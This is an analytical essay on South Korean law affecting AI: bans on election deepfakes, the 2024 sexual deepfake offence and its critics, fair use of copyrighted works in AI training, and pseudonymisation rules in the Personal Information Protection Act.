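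According to a government press release, Prime Minister Kim Min-seok held the ministers' meeting for the 3 June 2026 local elections on 14 April, more than a month earlier than usual, because of the threat from AI-made false news. Ahn (2026) reported in *Over 10,000 ‘AI·deepfake illegal election materials’ proliferated during the presidential election* that the interior ministry also had a new detection model ready. By 28 May deletion requests had passed 10,300, and officials expected the total to exceed that of 2025. Like the older figures on deleted election posts, these totals do not show how many of the posts were harmless.

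The main argument for a complete ban is again that courts are slow. Days before the 2026 vote, police were investigating claims that a campaign for governor of Gyeongnam province had used deepfakes to defame an opponent, according to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Videos Used for Election Misinformation* (2026). A complete ban lets officials act sooner because they do not have to establish whether a video is false before asking for its deletion.

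A court in Ulsan has since tested Open Net's preferred alternative. On 3 December 2026 it announced a fine of 2 million won for a would-be candidate who had circulated a fake video showing themselves on the cover of *Time*. *딥페이크 선거운동 첫 고발, 유죄 판결* (이, 2026) reports that this was the first case the authorities had referred under a newer rule that increases the penalty for false statements made with deepfakes. The court convicted the defendant of making a false statement, without needing the 90-day ban. This supports Open Net's claim that the law can deal with deception directly, although the verdict came six months after the vote.

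The need for speed justifies deleting deceptive videos quickly, but not imprisoning someone who posts a clearly labelled parody. A narrower law could ban unlabelled deepfakes that show real people doing or saying things they never did. The candidate concerned could usually tell the commission at once whether the event had happened, so officials would lose little time.

By early December 2026, no ruling on Open Net's complaint had been reported. On 26 November, however, the Constitutional Court struck down an old ban on distributing documents that could influence an election during the 180 days before it. According to 장, the court found the restriction disproportionate, but its decision does not directly affect the 120-day rule now in force. The old ban and Article 82-8 both restrict a form of communication for a fixed period, whether or not the content is false. The ruling should therefore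 help Open Net, although the judges could still distinguish the two laws because a realistic fake video can deceive people in a way that an ordinary leaflet cannot.

### The sexual deepfake law of 2024

In August 2024, Korean media reported on Telegram chat rooms, some organised by school, in which users shared fake sexual images of classmates, teachers and other women they knew. *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people* (Jung, 2026) cites a report by the state-funded Korean Women's Development Institute, according to which reported deepfake sex crimes rose from 31 in 2020 to 550 in 2024. The 2020 figure was low partly because the specific offence was new that year. Deepfakes made up about 3.5% of the 15,612 digital sex crimes reported in 2024.

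Article 14-2 makes it a crime to edit or fabricate a photograph, video or recording of a person's face, body or voice, against that person's will, in a form that may cause sexual desire or shame. The Assembly toughened it on 26 September 2024 by 241 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that the maker intended to distribute the material. Making or distributing such material now carries up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won, and anyone who distributes it online for profit faces at least three years in prison. Distributing an image against the person's will is a crime even if that person agreed to its making.

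The amendment also created a penalty of up to three years in prison, or a fine of up to 30 million won, for possessing, buying, storing or viewing such material. On 25 September, the Legislation and Judiciary Committee added the word "knowingly" to protect people who did not realise what they were viewing, as The Asia Business Daily's *Possession and Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Crime Material Punished* (2024) explained. The next day, the opposition proposed deleting the word, and the Assembly removed it from the final text.

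The Asia Business Daily's *Possession or Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Material Punishable by Imprisonment* concluded that people could now be punished even if they did not know a video was a deepfake. That probably goes too far. Korean criminal law generally requires intent even when a law does not include the word "knowingly", so a person who opened a file without knowing what it contained should still have a defence. Some critics of the word had argued that it clashed with the terms used in other laws. However, deleting it may make it easier for police to start an investigation, which was one of the committee's concerns.

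### Park's objections

Park said in Nashville that the law "rightly bans non-consensual deep-fakes", but he thinks it goes too far because it does not require the material to be false or misleading, has no exception for satire, and punishes people who only possess or view such material. He made these objections in October 2025, in the speech and in his own chapter.

Park compares the offence with defamation. He explains that before the Assembly created a separate offence, the law treated a fake sexual image as a false visual statement about the person in it. If no reasonable viewer would believe the statement, it was not defamation. Article 14-2 removes this defence. He adds that the article could apply to a truthful sexual image if someone had changed only the colour of the sky.

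The comparison leaves out much of the harm. In September 2026, Judge Nam Min-young of the Seoul Southern District Court convicted a district official who had downloaded a colleague's photograph from the office's staff directory and used AI to make the two of them look like lovers. He posted the results on his social media profile four times. 박 (2026) reports in *동료 여직원 얼굴 AI로 합성해 '연인처럼' SNS에…50대 구청 공무원 벌금형* that the woman testified to feeling shame, humiliation and disgust when she saw them, and that rumours then spread at work. The judge fined him 5 million won for the sexual offence and 1 million won for defamation. A caption saying "made with AI" might have stopped the rumours, but it would not have given the woman any say in how he used her face.

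The Assembly went further and treated making such an image as a wrong in itself by removing the need to prove an intention to distribute. Park, however, argues that the harm occurs only when someone shares the image with a third party. His account explains damage to reputation, but it does not explain why a person should have to tolerate a classmate's collection of fake nude pictures of her until one leaks. It also fits badly with the older offence of filming someone sexually without consent, which Park himself describes as parallel to Article 14-2. That offence applies even though the film is truthful.

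Park is right that the offence is broad. In his chapter, he noted that a court had convicted a man under the filming offence for recording a woman in leggings, and predicted that judges could apply the same standard to deepfakes. Judge Nam did so 11 months later. The official argued that his images were not sexual, but the judge held that the law is not limited to nudity and can cover tight clothing that shows the shape of the body. The result seems fair in a case of workplace harassment, but the same standard could be much too harsh on someone who makes a silly picture of a celebrity in a tight costume.

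The law might also ban satire, and Park gives the example of a well-known nude figure of Donald Trump. A law about edited photographs, video and sound would probably not cover a statue, but it could cover a realistic picture of the same subject. Politicians are entitled to less protection from ridicule than private citizens. But an exception for satire would need careful limits, because people who make pornographic images of women in politics could also call their work satire. A court could ask whether the sexual content helps make a political point or only degrades the person shown.

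Park's objection to punishing viewers is stronger. He accepts that a state may punish people for possessing real child sexual abuse material, because demand for it encourages others to abuse children. He does not think this reasoning covers adult deepfakes, which can be made without a sexual crime against a child. But he agrees that the law should ban non-consensual deepfakes. If making one is rightly a crime, people who pay for it or join a chat room to request more encourage that crime. This argument supports penalizing buyers and collectors, but it gives much less support to imprisoning someone who opens a link once and closes it.

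### Falsity, consent and people who do not exist

Park objects to both laws because neither requires falsity. The objection is much more persuasive against the election law, which exists to stop voters from being misled. Consent would be a poor test for that law, because the would-be candidate in Ulsan obviously agreed to the fake *Time* cover and still deceived people with it. For sexual images, the test should be whether the person shown consented, which does not depend on whether viewers know the image is fake. Open Net's objection can therefore succeed against Article 82-8 without weakening the main prohibition in Article 14-2.

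A bill now before the Assembly would also make consent irrelevant. Representative Huh Young and nine other members of the ruling Democratic Party want to criminalise AI-made sexual material about fictional people who could be mistaken for real ones. The penalties would match those of Article 14-2, including up to three years in prison for viewing. Jung reported in August 2026 that the bill had gone to a subcommittee of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee for detailed review.

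An acquittal in Goyang, near Seoul, illustrates the gap the sponsors want to close. Prosecutors accused a man of sharing AI-generated images of naked women in a Telegram chat room. His lawyer argued that the women did not exist. The court acquitted him because the evidence did not establish that there were any real victims.

In June 2026 the Constitutional Court upheld a minimum sentence of five years for commercially distributing sexual abuse material with virtual images of children (박, 2026, *헌재 "'가상 아동 성착취물'도 징역 5년 이상, 합헌"*). The ruling makes the court less likely to follow the US Supreme Court decision that Park cites, which protected virtual images made without real children. But the Korean case concerned children and commercial distribution, and both reasons for a penalty are much weaker for the fictional adults and private viewing that Huh's bill covers.

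The sponsors also say that such material causes sexual humiliation or disgust. An invented woman cannot feel humiliated, and disgust alone is a poor reason to imprison a viewer. Their better argument is that a man who has used a real woman's photograph can claim she is fictional, and prosecutors may be unable to find her. The Assembly could address that problem with a narrower offence, such as distributing a realistic sexual image while claiming that it shows a real person. The present bill would also punish someone who generates a picture of an imaginary adult and never shows it to anyone.

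## Copyright and personal data in AI training

While the deepfake laws restrict what people may make with AI, copyright and privacy law apply earlier, when companies collect material to build it. Developers train language models on huge numbers of texts, many of which are copyrighted or contain personal data. Park wants developers to have easier access to such material, but he also wants people to keep some control over their own records.

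### Is training a kind of reading?

Copyright protects how an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself or the facts in the work. Anyone can read a newspaper and repeat its facts without permission. Park asks why the rule should change when a machine reads it. According to Open Net's *Data governance for open data* (2025), he told a summit in Spain that extracting data had never raised a copyright issue. In his view, the debate began only because AI can also produce text or pictures that resemble the original.

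The comparison with reading is incomplete because a developer normally has to download and store works before training on them, while a human reader makes no copy. Copyright owners control copying, so the legal question is whether anything excuses those copies.

The most likely defense is fair use, under Article 35-5 of the Copyright Act. (Park's chapter cites Article 35-2, which covers the temporary copies a computer makes while someone uses a work.) Korea adopted the clause, which took effect in 2012, because of its free trade agreement with the United States. The clause allows uses that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the type of work, the amount used, and the effect on the work's current or potential market.

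SPRI, a Korean software policy institute, argues that copyright law assumes a human audience, but a machine looking for patterns does not enjoy the work. CCIA told the Korea Copyright Commission in December 2024 that training is already fair use. It argued that developers extract unprotected facts and patterns, that the public never sees the copies, and that a single work usually has little effect on a large model.

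Korean officials have been more cautious. The culture ministry and the Copyright Commission issued guidelines on 16 January 2024, which Park discusses in his chapter for Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues. The two bodies advised developers to secure a legal basis before using copyrighted works, since nobody knew whether training was fair use. They also stated without explanation that training "requires the consent of copyright holders", yet advised owners who object to say so in contracts or to block automated programs from their websites. These positions are inconsistent, because an owner whose consent is necessary should not have to object. The guidelines are only advice and do not bind the courts.

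Park's main concern is access to knowledge. More and more people learn from AI summaries, and he argues that they will receive inferior information if *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* stop AI from collecting facts from their articles. This harm is real, but the example also supports the publishers' case. Newspapers lose readers when people read summaries instead, and a court applying the fair use clause must consider such losses. Developers also tend to copy whole works, which counts against them.

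Korean creators and broadcasters have opposed the unauthorised use of their work to train AI. In January 2025, the broadcasters KBS, MBC and SBS sued Naver for training its AI on their news without permission. Creators and broadcasters discussed unauthorised training at a National Assembly seminar that July, according to Asia Economy's *AI's Unauthorized Use of Creative Works*. The Korean Music Copyright Association also requires a written promise that nobody used AI to compose a song before registering it.

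Park predicts in his chapter that US fair use rulings will settle the question of AI training for Korea. In the Nashville speech published by Open Net, he said, "Korea will dutifully follow whatever the first world decides." Korean judges will probably study the US rulings, since Korea's fair use clause follows the American model. But they do not have to follow them, and the plaintiffs in the Naver case are asking a Korean court to address training directly.

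### Exceptions, licences and payment

In September 2025, without waiting for the courts, the ministry for small businesses was preparing a bill with a text-and-data-mining exception, according to Asia Economy's *[Exclusive] Government to Ease Data Regulations Hindering AI Training*. Such an exception lets computers copy works for analysis without the owner's permission. At a National AI Strategy Committee roundtable on 15 January 2026, the AI industry and copyright holders disagreed over compensation and the risk of delaying the industry, according to Asia Economy's *AI Industry and Copyright Holders at Odds*.

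A month later, the committee and the science ministry published the government's AI Action Plan. It proposes different treatment for three groups:

- **Works with an existing market**, such as news, books and broadcast music. The government would encourage developers to buy licences.
- **Works without such a market.** Owners could mark their works as closed to training. If they did not, or if nobody knew who the owner was, developers with lawful access could use the works first and share revenue later.
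- **Works used for AI of wide public benefit**, such as the models of government-backed "national champion" companies. The government wants the existing fair use clause to cover this training.

The plan would not give Park the access he wants to newspapers, because they belong to the first group. It also favours the industries that are already best organised. A broadcaster could negotiate a price before training starts, while an illustrator with no collecting society would have to mark every picture or hope for a share later. A court may consider a model's public benefit, but the special treatment of national champions is still hard to justify under the fair use clause because Korean companies copy as much as foreign ones.

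More licensing could also weaken the case for fair use. Once newspapers regularly sell training licences, they can more easily show that unlicensed training costs them a sale.

The government set a deadline of the third quarter of 2026 for sending a Copyright Act amendment to the Assembly. A separate bill on public-benefit AI was due by the end of the year. Rights holders were still trying to stop the text and data mining exception on 14 May, when they sent a letter, *Text and Data Mining (TDM) exception for copyrighted works* (2026), asking the committee and Representative Kim Dong-ah to leave the current law unchanged.

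Open Net appears to have published no formal opinion on a text-and-data-mining bill. Its researcher Oh Kyoungmi came closest to giving one at two public discussions in 2025. In July, she opposed copyright levies on large AI platforms because the companies could pass the cost on to users, according to Open Net's *[Panel Discussion] Copyright Issues of Generative AI* (2025). She preferred a "non-transferable creator right". In November, she supported "opt-out" settings as the default, according to Open Net's *[Urgent Discussion] Diagnosing Cultural and Artistic Creative Labor and Seeking Alternatives* (2026). Her position is close to the government's plan for the second group if this means developers may use a work until its author objects, but closer to the creators' position if it means every work starts out excluded.

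Oh also asked why people judge AI more harshly than human artists, who learn styles from others and receive copyright in their own work. One answer is scale, since no human artist can learn from millions of pictures and supply thousands of customers a day.

Park explained the creator right in Spain. Authors often sell their copyright too cheaply, so the law would entitle them to a small payment whenever someone exploits their work publicly, and they could not sign this right away. He said Spain and 20 other countries have such a right, and Open Net has promoted a bill for it with Korean artists' groups. The right would help a screenwriter whose old film returns to television. But training happens inside a company, so authors would receive nothing for it under this right unless the law counted training as public exploitation.

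Park is less keen on payment for training itself. He told an association of Korean lawyers in September 2025 that AI operators could not afford to pay every time their machines read a book, according to Open Net (2025). He relied partly on exhaustion, the rule that a rights owner who has sold a product cannot charge again when the buyer enjoys it. But that rule does not normally allow the buyer to make another copy. His point about cost is stronger for start-ups than for the largest developers, which can afford licences. A duty to buy licences could therefore leave training data in the hands of the "big players" whose advantage he wants to reduce.

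### Court decisions behind a paywall

Park's first privacy example is the database of court judgments. In November 2025, he said that people must pay 1,000 won (about US$0.70) to view each judgment (Open Net, 2025), so viewing a million would cost a developer 1 billion won. In Nashville, he said the judgments were still not available for machine learning because of privacy concerns. In his chapter, he also blames the offence of defamation by true statements.

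The Supreme Court says the fee pays for removing personal details. AI could do this almost for free, but the court has refused to rely on it because of its error rate. That caution makes sense in a rape case, where one missed name could expose the victim, but less so in a contract dispute between two companies. The courts could start using AI in commercial cases and keep human checks for sensitive cases.

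The court sometimes hides more than privacy requires. In the published version of its July 2025 judgment on pseudonymisation, it replaced the defendant company's name with circles, even though the privacy law protects only people and the press had named the company years earlier.

### Data that nobody may re-identify

That judgment concerned Park's second example. Pseudonymisation replaces identifying details so that nobody can recognise a person without additional information. A hospital might swap patients' names for codes before using their records to train a medical model. Since 2020, the Personal Information Protection Act has allowed the use of such data without consent for statistics, scientific research and archives in the public interest. Kyoungsic Min's *Pseudonymization as a gateway to AI data use* contrasts this with the EU, where a company must first find a legal basis for using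 the data, and pseudonymisation only strengthens its case.

Article 28-5 of the Act bans re-identification without exception. Civil society groups had demanded the ban to protect privacy, but Park says it now works against the people it was meant to help. To remove a patient's record from a study at her request, a hospital must first re-identify it. According to Park, companies use the ban to turn down such requests.

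A second rule, Article 28-7, takes away people's rights to inspect pseudonymised data or stop its use. It originally applied whatever the purpose of the pseudonymisation. In October 2020, Open Net demanded that it cover only data pseudonymised for research, statistics or archives, and the Assembly later made this change. Companies that pseudonymise records for other purposes can no longer rely on Article 28-7, but the ban on re-identification is still an obstacle to exercising these rights.

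Open Net also worked with Representative Min Byung-duk on a bill to add an exception to the ban, but the effort had not succeeded by September 2025. According to Takagi and Hyun (2024), the Constitutional Court rejected complaints from several civic groups against the rules on pseudonymised data in October 2023.

People could still try to object before pseudonymisation, while the company knows whose record it holds. An SK Telecom subscriber emailed the company on 19 October 2020 to ask it not to pseudonymise his data for research, statistics or archives. The company refused, and he and four other subscribers sued in February 2021. They won in the first two courts, as Asia Economy's *Court Orders "SKT Must Stop Using Pseudonymization for Personal Data"* reported.

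On 18 July 2025, in case 2024Da210554, the Supreme Court of Korea (2025) unanimously overturned the High Court's decision and sent the case back. Article 37 lets people stop the "processing" of their data, and the justices held that pseudonymisation is not processing. Their main reasons were that the Act defines the two terms separately, that pseudonymisation lowers the risk to privacy while processing can create one, and that the Assembly had wanted to encourage the use of data for new technologies such as AI.

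Open Net (2025) called the decision illogical. The Act's definition of processing includes editing and destroying data, and Open Net describes pseudonymisation as partial destruction. The justices rejected the comparison with destruction but did not explain why replacing a name with a code is not editing. The Act's definition of pseudonymisation, which the justices quote, also counts against their decision because it describes pseudonymisation as "processing" data so that nobody can recognise the person.

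The court's better argument concerned the purpose of the law. The legal scholar Kim Hyun-kyung had criticised the High Court's ruling because companies must pseudonymise data before they can do research on it in that form. If people can veto that step, the permission to use the data without consent loses much of its value. Many refusals could also distort a medical study if, for example, the sickest patients opted out.

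The law could give people a limited right to object. Open Net wants Korea to follow the EU, where researchers can refuse a request if it would seriously hamper their work. Park would allow pseudonymisation without consent but give people a reasonable right to object, and he would allow re-identification when someone wants to exercise that right. This is a better compromise than the present rules, which do not let people object before or after pseudonymisation. Park says some civil society groups have responded to those rules by demanding a halt to all pseudonymisation, which would leave developers with less data.

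KLRI's *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing* (2025) explains that the regulator's July 2024 guide also allows developers to train AI on information that is already public, if their legitimate interests clearly outweigh the rights of the people concerned. Park was therefore wrong to say in November 2025 that Korean law does not recognise legitimate interests as a basis for using data.

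Bills by lawmakers Min Byung-duk and Koh Dong-jin would go further, letting developers train on original, unmasked personal data without new consent. The regulator would have to approve each use in advance, and developers would have to show that pseudonymised data would not be enough. Approval by a regulator may prevent the worst abuses, but it would not give individuals the right to object, which the SK Telecom subscribers wanted.

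### Who should choose the training data?

Park presented his own proposals abroad in the autumn of 2025. In Nashville, he praised Current AI, a project launched in France earlier that year to pool data from several governments and make it openly available, and complained that Korea had nothing similar. The Action Plan has since promised a national platform by the end of 2026 that would show developers where to find public and private data, though the platform would not pool data with other countries.

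In Spain, Park argued that governments should let businesses reuse public data because one company's use does not prevent another's. Korean agencies had resisted sharing freight train schedules and bus arrival times, but agreed after campaigners showed that commercial use could serve the public. This is the easiest of his proposals to support, since sharing a bus timetable doesn't raise questions about paying authors or protecting patients' privacy.

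He also wants to improve training data by "removing bias, hate, and falsity". He does not trust the government to do this and suggests that civil society groups and engineers work together, as in the Southeast Asian Collaborative Policy Network, to write a kind of textbook for machines.

The proposal is hard to reconcile with Open Net's objection to officials who judge truth. It is less dangerous than censorship because nobody goes to prison, the original article stays online and a developer can choose other data. But activists and engineers, like officials, cannot prove every true claim immediately. If they remove an early report of corruption from the training data because the minister denies it, the journalist may never find out, and the model may learn only the denial. By Park's account, this would matter more as people rely more on AI for knowledge.

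The risk is greatest if small developers have no affordable alternative to the shared data. The curators could reduce it by labelling disputed material instead of deleting it and by publishing their criteria, so that others could make a different selection. Bias is often easier to correct than falsehood. If a medical dataset contains too few women, the curators can add more women's records without deciding whose account is true.
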